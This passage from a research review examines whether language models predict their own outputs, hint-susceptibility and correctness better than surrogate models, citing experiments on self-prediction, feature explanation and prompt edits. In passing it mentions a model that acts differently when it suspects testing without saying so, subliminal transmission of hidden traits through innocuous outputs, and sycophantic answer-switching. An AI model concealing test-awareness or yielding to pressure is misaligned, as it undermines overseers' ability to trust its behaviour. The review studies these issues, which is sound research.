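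The chance that two models produce the same output drops quickly as the output gets longer. If they agree on each token with a probability of 75%, and the agreements are independent, they produce the same two-token output 56% of the time and the same twenty-token output 0.3% of the time. An imitator is therefore much more likely to match the animal names and option letters of the 2024 tests than whole paragraphs. But the T5 figures may be too optimistic for those tests, because translation and summarisation leave a model less freedom than a request for the next animal in a list.

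Results from newer draft models are harder to apply to a surrogate trained only on outputs. The draft model in *EAGLE-3* (2025), for example, reads the large model's internal activations as well as its text, so high agreement between the two shows how well a predictor can do with that extra access.

### What an outsider cannot learn

Saying that a surrogate "cannot learn" something about the target can mean that this particular surrogate failed, or that no outsider could have succeeded with the same records. Information theory offers a way to separate the two. Let

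- *x* be the new prompt
- *Y* be the target's output on that prompt, or a property of the output
- *D* be the records that the outsider has
- *W* be the target's weights, which the outsider doesn't know.

The uncertainty about *Y* for an ideal outsider, who draws every valid conclusion from the records, is *H*(*Y* | *x*, *D*). It is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Someone who had the weights and unlimited computation would still be uncertain by *H*(*Y* | *x*, *W*), averaged over the sets of weights that the records leave possible. That remainder is pure sampling noise. The difference is the outsider's deficit:

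*I*(*Y*; *W* | *x*, *D*) = *H*(*Y* | *x*, *D*) − *H*(*Y* | *x*, *W*).

The left side is the information the weights would add about the output for an outsider who already has the prompt and the records. The last term omits the records because they add no information about a fresh output once the weights are known. At temperature 0 the last term is essentially zero, so the deficit is all of the ideal outsider's remaining uncertainty.

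To see how the deficit behaves, suppose the records are consistent with only two types of target. For the second character of an animal name, type A gives "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%, while type B gives "a" 10% of the time and "e" 90%. The table compares an outsider that assigns the two types equal probability with one whose additional records make type A 95% likely.

| | Type A 50% likely | Type A 95% likely |
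|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty given the records | 0.971 bits | 0.915 bits |
| Sampling noise | 0.675 bits | 0.861 bits |
| Outsider's deficit | 0.296 bits | 0.054 bits |
| Best expected accuracy from the records | 60% | 67% |
| Best expected accuracy from the weights | 80% | 71% |

The outsider has about the same total uncertainty in both cases, but in the second, most of it is noise that knowing the weights wouldn't remove. The most anyone could gain by knowing the weights therefore falls from 20 percentage points to 4.

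On average, further records can only reduce the deficit, by exactly the information they carry about *Y*, though a single misleading record can increase it for a while. Records of the same prompt, or of prompts that the target treats in the same way, help most, and irrelevant ones don't change the deficit. Blandfort and Pawar found that even closely related evidence can be weak. They ran target models on newly generated scenarios meant to stand in for an evaluation, and the models' behaviour in them had an average correlation of only 0.14 with their behaviour on the evaluation itself. The exception was misbehaviour by models acting as agents, where the correlation was 0.56. Even a perfect imitator would have learned little about the evaluation from most of those scenarios, because the target's real behaviour in them was a poor guide to its behaviour on the evaluation.

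The deficit is zero only if every target consistent with the records would give the same outputs with the same probabilities on the new prompt; otherwise, the weights contain information that the outsider lacks. Almost no finite set of records meets this condition, so finding a deficit is unsurprising. Its size and how fast it shrinks as records are added matter more. Li and colleagues use privileged access to build explainers that need less training data. Some of the target's advantage may likewise be that it needs fewer examples, and an outsider could make up for that with more records.

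Binder also notes that a model depends on the random numbers that set its initial weights as well as on its training data. In a deterministic world, someone who had those numbers and an enormous amount of computation could rerun the training and simulate the finished model perfectly. A surrogate trained on some thousands of records has far less information and computing power, so when it misses a fact about the model, a better-equipped outsider might still have been able to predict it.

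Real surrogates also fall short of the ideal outsider. If a surrogate assigns probabilities to the possible outputs, its average logarithmic loss, which measures in bits how much the actual outputs surprise it, is

*H*(*Y* | *x*, *W*) + *I*(*Y*; *W* | *x*, *D*) + *K*.

Here *K* is the average divergence between the ideal outsider's probabilities and the surrogate's. Better fine-tuning on the same records can reduce only *K*. The 2024 experiments measured the combined effect of all three terms, and in accuracy instead of bits, so they don't show how much of the gap came from missing information and how much from poor learning. The flat scaling curves don't separate the two either, since they would look the same whether the extra records were uninformative or the surrogate had failed to use them.

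A large deficit also doesn't show that the target can use the missing information when asked about it. The target's weights determine its output on *x*, but a hypothetical question about *x* is a different prompt, and the target has to work out from that prompt how it would behave on *x*. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's weights almost completely determine the third word of its output, yet even after training it could not predict that word better than a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Measured in log loss, the deficit is the most by which a target could beat an ideal outsider, and a target that can't access the relevant information may not beat one at all.

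## Is the advantage due to self-knowledge or to similarity?

Similarity may explain much of the self-prediction advantage, since no model is more like the target than the target itself. If so, Llama beat its GPT-4o surrogate because GPT-4o is a very different model, and a model nearly identical to Llama would have done about as well as Llama. Binder and colleagues did not test a model that similar. Two later studies included models closely related to the target and found little or no extra benefit from being the target itself, but neither repeated the 2024 task.

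### The regression analogy

A reader of the 2024 preprint made the objection online with an analogy from statistics. If you split a dataset randomly in half and fit both a linear regression (a straight line) and a logistic regression (an S-shaped curve) to each half, the two lines may well agree with each other more than either agrees with a curve. That agreement would come from their shared form and would not show that linear regression introspects.

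Members of the research team replied that the advantage is not automatic. Before fine-tuning, Llama predicted GPT-3.5 better than GPT-3.5 predicted itself, and GPT-4 predicted itself only a little better than other models did. This is a fair answer to the claim that the result was obvious, but it doesn't rule out similarity as the explanation. Without fine-tuning, models may mishandle an odd type of question, in which case similarity would help only after fine-tuning had taught them the format.

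Another reader suggested that the fine-tuning might teach a model to ignore the words "if you were asked" and treat the hypothetical question as a plain one, such as "What is the third letter of the next country in this list?" Each model would then give the third letter of its own answer, as the 2024 surrogates often seem to have done, and the target would predict its answers better than the surrogate without using any knowledge about itself.

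The team agreed that the words "if you were asked" might not matter, but pointed out that the model still has to find a property of an answer it never writes down. The reader compared this to naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which models can also do. The team replied that any capable model could work out the mother's name from facts in its training data, whereas surrogates trained on the target's outputs could not work out the target's answers. By then the two sides nearly agreed on the mechanism and differed mainly over whether to call it introspection.

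The reader also proposed a harder test. A model with a real picture of itself should be able to predict, without composing the review internally, that its review of a violent film would be negative. A member of the team agreed that longer responses would make a better test, but noted that another model could learn about the dislike of violent films by observing the same behaviour. The 2024 results give little sign of such a higher-level picture, since most of the models failed to predict properties that depend on a whole story.

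### Why the 2024 design can't settle it

A small extension of the earlier two-by-two calculation shows what is missing. Suppose that a predictor's accuracy depends on its skill, the target's predictability and two further terms:

- *β* × *m*, where *m* is the similarity between predictor and target, equal to 1 when they are the same model
- *γ*, a bonus that applies only when they are the same model.

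Skill and predictability cancel as before, and the self-prediction bonus for a pair of models becomes

*s* = *β*(1 − *m*) + *γ*.

Under the pure similarity account, *γ* is zero, and the bonus of about 15 points for GPT-4o and Llama could come entirely from the first term. The team chose prompts that different models tend to answer differently, which lowers *m* and makes that term larger. To measure *γ*, researchers need a pair of models with *m* close to 1, or enough pairs at different levels of similarity to estimate *β*.

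### Do a model's judgements reflect its own probabilities?

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, took the second route. They tested 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, and did not fine-tune any of them. The pairs ranged from models with little in common to OLMo models that differed only in the random numbers that set their initial weights.

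For each test item, the team measured a model's preference between two options in two ways. The direct measure is the difference between the log probabilities the model gives the two options as text. The prompted measure comes from asking the model which option is better. In an invented example, a sentence begins "She poured the tea into the", and the options are "cup" and "hat". If the model gives "cup" a probability of 20% and "hat" 1%, its direct preference is ln(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. When asked to choose between the numbered options, it might favour "cup" by 60% to 40% when "cup" comes first and by 70% to 30% when it comes second. Its prompted preference is the average of ln(60/40) and ln(70/30), or about 0.63. Averaging over both orders cancels any bias towards answering "1".

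One experiment used 1,048 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. To avoid items that every model finds easy, the analysis covered only the 294 pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed with the rest. In the other experiment, models chose the better next word in four sets of 1,000 items, taken from Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two sets have no correct answers for all the models to agree on.

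If models have privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than a very similar model's. Song and colleagues measured similarity in two ways. They sorted pairs of models into five categories: a model with itself, versions with different random starts, base and instruction-tuned versions of one model, other members of the same family, and unrelated models. They also calculated how strongly two models' direct preferences correlate, which requires no prompting.

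On grammar, the models' prompted preferences correlated poorly with their own probabilities, at 0.25 or less. The match with unrelated models' probabilities was only 0.03 worse, and the match with each of the three categories of related models was not significantly different from the match with the model itself. After adjusting for the measured similarity between models, the match was 0.05 better for unrelated models and for members of the same family than for the model itself. Word prediction showed the same pattern on all four sets, and the result held among the largest models alone.

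Adjusting for similarity in this way can hide real self-access, though. Suppose a model's answers depend only on its own probabilities plus some noise, and correlate with them at 0.2. If another model's probabilities correlate with the first model's at 0.5, the first model's answers will correlate with them at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The match falls in proportion to similarity, and the first model, whose similarity to itself is 1, lies on the same line as the others. A regression would therefore find no same-model effect, even though the answers depend on no other model's probabilities.

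The results on grammar also don't fit well with the idea that the answers come only from a model's own probabilities. In that case, the adjusted difference should be about zero, but the model did worse than its similarity to itself would predict. The answers seem more likely to draw on knowledge of English that all the models share, which is close to what Song and colleagues conclude.

This is good evidence about ordinary judgements of language, but weaker evidence about the 2024 result. The models in the 2024 experiment were trained on thousands of examples to predict their own outputs, whereas these models had no such training. The prompts also asked about English ("Is the following sentence acceptable in English?"), so even a model with perfect access to its own probabilities would have no particular reason to report them. Song and colleagues suggest that the 2024 advantage may be due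 to the self-prediction training and to the lack of a control for similarity. They also accept that other settings, such as larger closed models, might produce a positive result.

### Close relatives explain a model as well as it explains itself

Li and colleagues did train their predictors, which included close relatives of the target. Their main experiment concerns the target's internal activity rather than its outputs. As a language model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called an activation. A *feature* is a direction in the space of these activations that tends to correspond to something recognisable in the text. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names.

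The team inserted features from the target model, Llama-3.1-8B, into explainer models as if each feature were a word in the prompt, and trained the explainers to describe what the features respond to. The reference descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The team tested the explainers on 1,550 new features, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how closely each description matched the reference. To see if the training carried over, they also tested the explainers on whole activations and differences between pairs of activations. These have no reference descriptions, so the score is the correlation between the real activity and the activity another model predicts from the description.

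| Explainer | Features (judge's score) | Whole activations | Activation differences | Similarity to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 | 0.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, unaligned | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 | |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 | 54% |

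All scores are out of 100, and similarity is the correlation between the target's and the explainer's activity along the target's features.

Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with the same architecture and very similar training, explained the target as well as the target explained itself on all three tests. The instruction-tuned version matched the target on the judge's score and did slightly worse on the other two tests. Qwen did worse on all three, and much worse on whole activations.

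Qwen may share concepts with Llama despite its similarity of 0.1%, because two networks trained separately can represent the same concept in different directions. A feature taken from one must then be translated before the other can use it. Li and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama-3.1-70B each an extra layer for this translation, which started with random weights and was trained with the rest of the model. For the 70B model, they also tried training the layer beforehand on ordinary web text, to map the target's activations as closely as possible onto the explainer's.

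That alignment raised the 70B model's score on features from 63.9 to 74.1, closing 83% of its gap to the target. The gap closed by 57% on whole activations and 42% on activation differences. The aligned model is still a different model from the target and can't draw on self-knowledge to predict it, so most of its original deficit on features came from a mismatch between the two models' representations.

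When the target was Google's Gemma-2-9B, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on the target's features, higher than the 43.5 Gemma-2-9B scored on its own. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5. Li and colleagues attribute the instruction-tuned version's higher score to the extra abilities that came with instruction tuning.

The paper's results support an advantage shared by a family of closely related models. The paper presents them as evidence of privileged access, which fits the comparison with Qwen, but Llama-3-8B is also an outside model, and its equally good scores are a counterexample on this task. The same caution applies to the finding that self-explanation needs less data. With 1,024 training features per layer, 0.8% of the total, the target Llama model reached 71% of its final judge score, while Qwen reached only 35% of its own. The team didn't run this comparison with Llama-3-8B, which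 might have learned just as fast as the target.

Li and colleagues also asked explainers to predict the effect of *activation patching*, which replaces part of a model's activations on one prompt with activations from another. For example, activations from "Rome is the capital of" might replace those from "Paris is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the target's answer changes, and to what. Qwen3-8B was fully correct about itself 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B predicting Qwen. Llama scored 48.6% on itself, compared with 41.7% for Qwen predicting Llama. Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself without the replacement activation, so most of its accuracy came from the prompt and not from reading the activation. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, but this experiment, like the team's experiment with hints, only compared models from unrelated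 families, so it can't show whether the advantage is due to self-knowledge or to similarity.

### What a same-base surrogate would bring

These findings suggest that a surrogate with the same base model as the target might have closed much of the 2024 gap. It would already share most of the target's representations and many of its preferences, so it would have less to learn from the records of its outputs. This evidence is indirect because describing an internal feature is a different task from predicting an output. An explainer that receives an activation has to interpret the target's internal representations, while a surrogate in the 2024 design receives only text.

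Even if a same-base surrogate predicted the target well, that would not show that the target's outputs alone are enough, because the surrogate's starting weights are also evidence about the target. If *B* stands for those weights, the outsider's deficit becomes *I*(*Y*; *W* | *x*, *D*, *B*), which is never larger than *I*(*Y*; *W* | *x*, *D*) and may be much smaller. A developer that has earlier versions of its model could still use such a surrogate to check the latest version without relying on its self-reports, but an outside auditor with only logs could not.

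Shared weights might also help a surrogate extract more from the records. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called *subliminal learning*, in which a student model picks up a teacher's traits from outputs that seem unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and test when it works. The experimenters instruct the teacher to love wolves, for example, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything else, fine-tune the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and ask the student about its favourite animal.

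The student sometimes names the teacher's favourite animal. In one test, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. So a model's outputs can contain information about its dispositions that a human reader would never find. If the effect depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights, a surrogate built from the target's base model could learn things from the target's records that a surrogate from another family could not.

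Nief and colleagues give reasons not to expect much from this. The effect depended on the rank of the low-rank adapters (LoRA) used for fine-tuning. The rate of wolf answers was 50.4% at rank 32, but 1.0% at rank 2 and 10.3% at rank 512. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared. When the test prompt lacked the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training, the rate at rank 32 fell to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 didn't show the effect. The claim that the effect is purely a product of LoRA is less secure for OpenAI's models, where Cloud and colleagues found it reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its fine-tuning method.

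### When neither account predicts the result

If either self-knowledge or similarity explains the advantage, a target model should predict itself better than an unrelated surrogate does. Two findings count against both explanations. Karvonen and colleagues found a tie on edited prompts, and in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 predicted the target models better than they predicted themselves.

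Similarity probably helps most when a predictor can use its own answer as a guess at the target's. This works for predicting the next animal in a list, but it is less useful for estimating a rate from a record of past behaviour.

### Lindsey's interpretation

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, offers an explanation consistent with both the 2024 advantage and the objection from similarity. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than other models are. He attributes this to a model's privileged access to its own learned abstractions, meaning the concepts and distinctions it acquired in training. But he doesn't think the results show that models use introspective mechanisms, which would involve explicit awareness of their own processing.

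He would therefore call the 2024 ability self-modelling, self-knowledge or self-simulation, and keep "introspection" for access to internal states. His criteria for introspective awareness require a model's description of an internal state to be accurate and to depend causally on that state, through a route that does not include the model's written output. The model must also represent internally that it is in the state. A model that predicts the second character of "Kingdom of Nejd" could fail this last requirement, because it can compute the phrase and then the letter "i" without representing that it would say this phrase.

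This seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, but the feature-description scores suggest that closely related models share many of a model's learned abstractions, so its access to them is privileged only compared with that of more distant models.

### A control that could separate the accounts

Researchers could repeat the 2024 experiment with a surrogate that is almost identical to the target. Song and colleagues point out that a self-prediction advantage is stronger evidence of privileged access when the other model is more similar. The OLMo models with different random starts would suit this test. The experimenters would record one model's outputs, train both models on the same questions about those outputs, tune the settings separately for each, and then swap the roles. No published study appears to have done this for behaviour.

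The comparison should focus on prompts that the two models answer differently. Suppose that the models agree on 90% of prompts and that the target predicts itself correctly 50% of the time, whether or not they agree. A twin that learned nothing from the records and always relied on its own answers might score 50% where the models agree and 10% where they differ. Its overall accuracy would be 46%, only 4 points below the target's, but the gap would be 40 points on the prompts where the models differ. A test of 10,000 prompts would include about 1,000 of these, enough to measure each model's accuracy on them with a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

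If the twin matched the target on those prompts, the records and a shared design and training history would be enough to predict this behaviour as well as the target does, and the target would have no privileged access to it. If the target still predicted itself clearly better after more records had stopped improving the twin's accuracy, similar design and training could not fully explain the advantage. The target would be using something in its own weights that the twin neither had nor learned. This might still be only the habit the online reader described, of working out an answer and reading a letter off it, because the same habit would lead the twin to the wrong answer on these prompts.

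## Can a model better predict its own reactions to hints, pressure and edited prompts?

The evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B predicted whether it would change an answer under pressure no better than a GPT-4o surrogate did. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each predicted how a hint would affect their own answers better than the other model could. But when predicting the effects of edits to everyday prompts, the same two models did no better on themselves than on each other. Models probably had an advantage at predicting themselves in the hint experiment because they could do well largely by answering the original question and ignoring the hint.

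Predicting how a model reacts to hints, pressure and edited prompts matters more in practice than predicting the second character of its answer. If a patient suggests a diagnosis and a model agrees, a doctor will want to know whether the model would have reached the same diagnosis without the suggestion. Binder and colleagues think that a self-prediction advantage here could help make models more honest and easier to explain.

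An auditor can often check whether a suggestion changed a model's answer by deleting the suggestion and running the prompt again, but this doesn't work for every cause. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested but never says so, and no clean edit would remove that suspicion. They use causes that an edit can remove as a stand-in for these harder cases, and acknowledge that the two may differ in important ways.

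### Pressure: "Are you sure?"

Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a target model would switch its answer when asked "Are you sure?" Switching just because the user expresses doubt is a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with the user. Llama 70B, trained on its own behaviour, predicted its reaction correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, scored 76.5%. Always guessing the most common answer would score 50%, so both models had learned to predict the behaviour, and failed training can't explain why Llama had no advantage in predicting itself.

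The surrogate's 2-point lead is too small to mean much, since two measurements of what should have been the same surrogate differed by more than 3 points elsewhere in the paper. The scores also don't rule out a self-prediction bonus. If GPT-4o were generally 10 points better at this sort of prediction, Llama could have a bonus of 8 points and still score 2 points lower. A bonus of 15 points, like the one in the main 2024 experiment, would require GPT-4o to be 17 points better, which seems unlikely because Llama was the slightly better predictor in that experiment.

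### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for self-prediction in a *hint setting*, where researchers add a cue, such as a suggested answer, to the prompt and ask whether it changed the target's answer. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, added a hint that named one of the four options at random, and recorded the target's most likely answer with and without the hint.

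The predictor saw the question and the hint but not the target's answer. It had to predict whether removing the hint would change that answer, and which letter the target would choose without the hint. The team trained each predictor on 12,642 questions and tested it on another 1,395.

| Target | Predictor | Both parts correct | Changed or unchanged (F1) | Letter without the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
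| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

The first and last score columns show the percentage of correct answers. The F1 score, also out of 100, is an average over the "changed" and "unchanged" cases. For each kind of case, it combines how often the predictor was right when it gave that answer with the share of actual cases it identified. A predictor that always gave the more common answer would have an F1 score of about 40 for Qwen and 39 for Llama.

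On the strictest measure, Qwen's advantage was 25.3 points and Llama's was 7.1. The calculation used earlier for GPT-4o and Llama 70B gives an average self-prediction bonus of about 16 points and makes Qwen the better predictor by about 9 points. As in the team's other comparisons between these two models, similarity could explain some or all of this bonus.

The format also allows the shortcut that Binder's team avoided by asking for a property of the output. The predictor has to name the letter the target would choose without the hint. When predicting itself, the target can find that letter by answering the question as if the hint weren't there.

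Qwen needed training to do even this. Before training, it predicted that removing the hint would change its answer only 8.6% of the time, but the answer actually changed on about two-thirds of the questions. On those questions, it predicted the right letter only 10.3% of the time. But the training may have taught Qwen little more than to ignore the hint.

For Qwen, the letter it would choose without a hint is almost enough to predict whether removing the hint changes its answer. A random hint matches that letter about a quarter of the time, so the two differ on roughly 1,046 test questions. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on 929 questions, so Qwen followed about 89% of the hints that contradicted its own answer. A predictor given Qwen's own answers could predict "changed" whenever the hint differed from them and be right about 92% of the time.

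The same rule fails for Llama. Li and colleagues used a different hint for each target model to get enough changed and unchanged answers. Qwen's hint stated the answer, while Llama's gave the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". Removing the hint changed Llama's answer on 518 questions, so Llama followed only about half of the hints that differed from its own answer. Predicting "changed" whenever the hint differed from Llama's own answer would be right about 62% of the time, slightly less often than always predicting "unchanged".

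Llama is therefore the better test of whether a model can predict when it will give in. Its lead on the changed-or-unchanged score was only 2.9 points (74.2 against 71.3), compared with 16.5 for Qwen. Qwen may be the better predictor in general, which would make Llama's lead look smaller. Still, most of the effect in this experiment seems to come from models reproducing their own answers, much as they did in the main 2024 experiment.

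Experimenters could easily remove the shortcut by telling both predictors what the target answers without the hint and using only hints that contradict that answer. Both would then predict whether the target switches to the hinted answer. If the target still predicted itself better than the surrogate did, it would have information about its own susceptibility to hints that the surrogate had not learned.

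### Edits to everyday prompts

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to study a wider range of causes than planted hints. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system in which one language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, investigates the behaviour of another. It has four steps:

1. The target answers tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each at temperature 1.
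2. The investigator looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It writes a yes-or-no question that can detect the behaviour in a single response.
3. The investigator tries 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, and the target answers each edited version another 30 times. A separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response, which gives the rate of the behaviour under each edit.
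4. A judge model scores how well the results support the investigator's explanation. The team keeps investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

The team then writes a claim about each of up to four edits per investigation, stating that the edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The claim counts as true if the measured shift was 50 points or more and false if it was 15 or less. The team leaves out edits with shifts in between.

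In one investigation, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min. With max set to 10 and min to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b, Gemma made it in only 1 of 30.

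The table shows how the thresholds would sort this and some of the investigator's other edits.

| Edit | Responses with the mistake | Shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename the parameters a and b | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Rename them range and offset | 20% | 67 points | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 points | Left out |
| Rename them upper and lower | 57% | 30 points | Left out |
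| Add a comment explaining what they do | 73% | 13 points | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 points | False |

The false claims are hard to spot because they come from ideas the investigator thought worth testing. For example, the explanatory comment barely helped, though it was reasonable to expect it to fix the mistake.

The wide gap between the thresholds protects the labels from sampling noise. With 30 responses per version and rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two rates is about 13 points, so a shift of 50 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The team used only 10 responses per version for the training data, which raises the standard error to about 22 points. Some training labels are therefore probably wrong, although both predictors learn from the same labels.

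To test for privileged access, Karvonen and colleagues used the same pair of models as Li's team. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict Qwen, then trained fresh copies of both to predict Llama. For each target, both predictors were trained with the same settings on the same 23,944 examples. The test sets contained 1,497 new claims about Qwen and 1,392 about Llama. The predictor read the original conversation, including one of the target's responses, and a claim that gave the behaviour's original rate and described the edit. It then answered yes or no to the claim.

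The self-trained model didn't beat the surrogate for either target. All four predictors approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which wasn't trained on either target and saw only the conversation and the claim.

The test was large enough to easily detect an advantage of 16 points, but it could have missed one of 2 points. If both predictors were right about 75% of the time, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, or somewhat more because several claims can come from one investigation.

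Another result from the same paper may explain why the targets had no advantage. The team gave Opus three tools that turn Gemma's internal activations into readable descriptions, and none of them improved its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but rarely included a claim that one caused the other. For one tool, a judge model found an explicit causal statement for only 3 of 479 true claims. If the activations don't show what causes a behaviour, a model may gain little from access to its own. But the tools may have missed information that is in the activations.

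### Why do the results conflict?

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from Li's. One of the two possible explanations they offer is that privileged access is fragile, which the tie on "Are you sure?" seems to support. The advantage in the hint experiment also varied a lot, from 7.1 to 25.3 points, when the target and the wording of the hint changed.

Untrained models are sensitive to wording. In the hint experiment, Qwen3-8B rarely predicted a change, but it almost always answered yes when Karvonen and colleagues asked about similar hints in their own claim format. Still, calling the effect fragile explains little unless we know which changes make it disappear.

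They also suggest that a private signal takes more data to appear on varied tasks, because the target's general habits take longer to learn. If so, the target should pull ahead as the training set grows. The limited evidence so far doesn't support this. In a separate run, the team trained Qwen on 36,824 examples about itself, about 50% more than before, and it only equalled Opus. That run had no surrogate, so it doesn't show whether Qwen would have pulled ahead of Llama. When Li's team trained models to describe internal features, the target's lead over Qwen was largest when data were scarce.

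More data would be affordable, since the 28,330 investigations behind Qwen's training data cost about $26,000, or roughly $0.90 each. Training both models on sets of increasing size would show whether a gap appears between them.

Differences in format seem a better explanation than either of these. In the hint experiment, the behaviour is a single letter, which the model can compute in one pass because it sees almost the whole prompt. A CHIVE claim is about how often something happens across 30 sampled responses of up to 500 tokens each, and the predictor gets a description of the edit rather than the edited prompt. A model can't simulate all of that before answering yes or no. The 2024 models also failed on most properties of long outputs. "Are you sure?" is an intermediate case, since the model has to predict its reply to a second message.

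The predictors also start with different information. A CHIVE predictor sees one of the target's responses and the original rate of the behaviour, from which an outsider can learn a lot about how the target handles that prompt. In the hint experiment, the surrogate has to guess the target's answer, and this is where it does worst compared with the target.

The choice of test claims may also favour outsiders by excluding the cases where a model's private information would help most. Karvonen and colleagues removed claims with vague causes, such as small wording changes that switch a character's name from Sarah to Anna, because they didn't expect anyone to be able to predict them. They also removed edits that changed several things at once or whose effects they couldn't reproduce. These filters made the test cleaner and left 1,497 of the 4,041 claims about Qwen.

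The unfiltered data offer weak evidence of this. The team scored predictors on how well they separated true claims from false ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. On claims with vague causes, the Qwen model trained on 36,824 examples scored 0.848 and Opus scored 0.822, but the two were level on the filtered set. Qwen's training could explain its lead without any privileged access. Testing the trained Llama surrogate on the same claims would help show whether it does.

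Many CHIVE investigations also concern mistakes, and in these cases being the target could even be a handicap. A model that misreads a function because of its parameter names may misread it again when asked about the effect of renaming them. Another model that reads the code correctly has a better chance of identifying the error.

### Predicting hints after training on other edits

Another experiment comes close to connecting the two conflicting results. Karvonen and colleagues took the Qwen model trained on 36,824 CHIVE examples and asked it about hints, which its training had not targeted. In one test, users described a personal conflict and said who they thought was at fault. In the other, MMLU questions came with cues such as a professor's supposed answer. Each test had 150 cases where the cue had changed the answer and 150 where it had made little difference.

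On users' opinions, Qwen was correct 86.5% of the time and Opus 77.5%, calculated from the team's figures. On MMLU, Qwen scored 65% and Opus 82.5%. The team suggests that Opus did well on MMLU partly because answers that stayed the same when the cue was removed were more likely to be correct, and a capable model can check whether an answer is correct.

The only outside predictor in these tests was Opus, which had no training on Qwen, so Qwen's lead on opinions isn't evidence of privileged access. The Llama surrogate has learned from the same kind of claims about Qwen and could take the same tests. If Qwen, trained on the same number of examples as the surrogate, beat it on hints after tying with it on everyday prompts, the type of question would matter more than the amount of training data. If they tied again, the advantage that Li's team found would look more like a result of the team's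 answer format.

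## Can a model better predict whether its own answers will be right?

The evidence so far suggests that a model is barely better than other models at predicting whether its own answers will be right. When the predictors see only the question, the model's advantage is so small that it could be chance. When they also see the model's answer, another model that knows more about the subject often predicts better.

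This task differs from predicting a choice because correctness also depends on the world. Binder and colleagues note that the behaviour properties they study are simple functions of the output, whereas correctness depends on a truth that the model can't access directly. Suppose a model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. By simulating its own answer, it can predict that the second character will be "y", but not that the answer will be wrong. Another model that has learned that the capital is Canberra can spot the error without knowing anything about the target.

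The target's own probabilities help predict whether its answer is right. A model that divides its probability between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne is more likely to be wrong than one that puts nearly all of it on one city. But another model can often tell from the question that the target is likely to be wrong, because obscure facts are hard for most models.

### The first test across two models

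Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. If 20 of the 30 were correct, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know". They added an output layer that produces a probability and fine-tuned it together with the rest of the model.

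The largest model, with 52 billion weights, reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions. AUROC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's estimates also changed sensibly with context. It estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Any reader can see that the article contains the answer, so this increase isn't evidence of self-knowledge.

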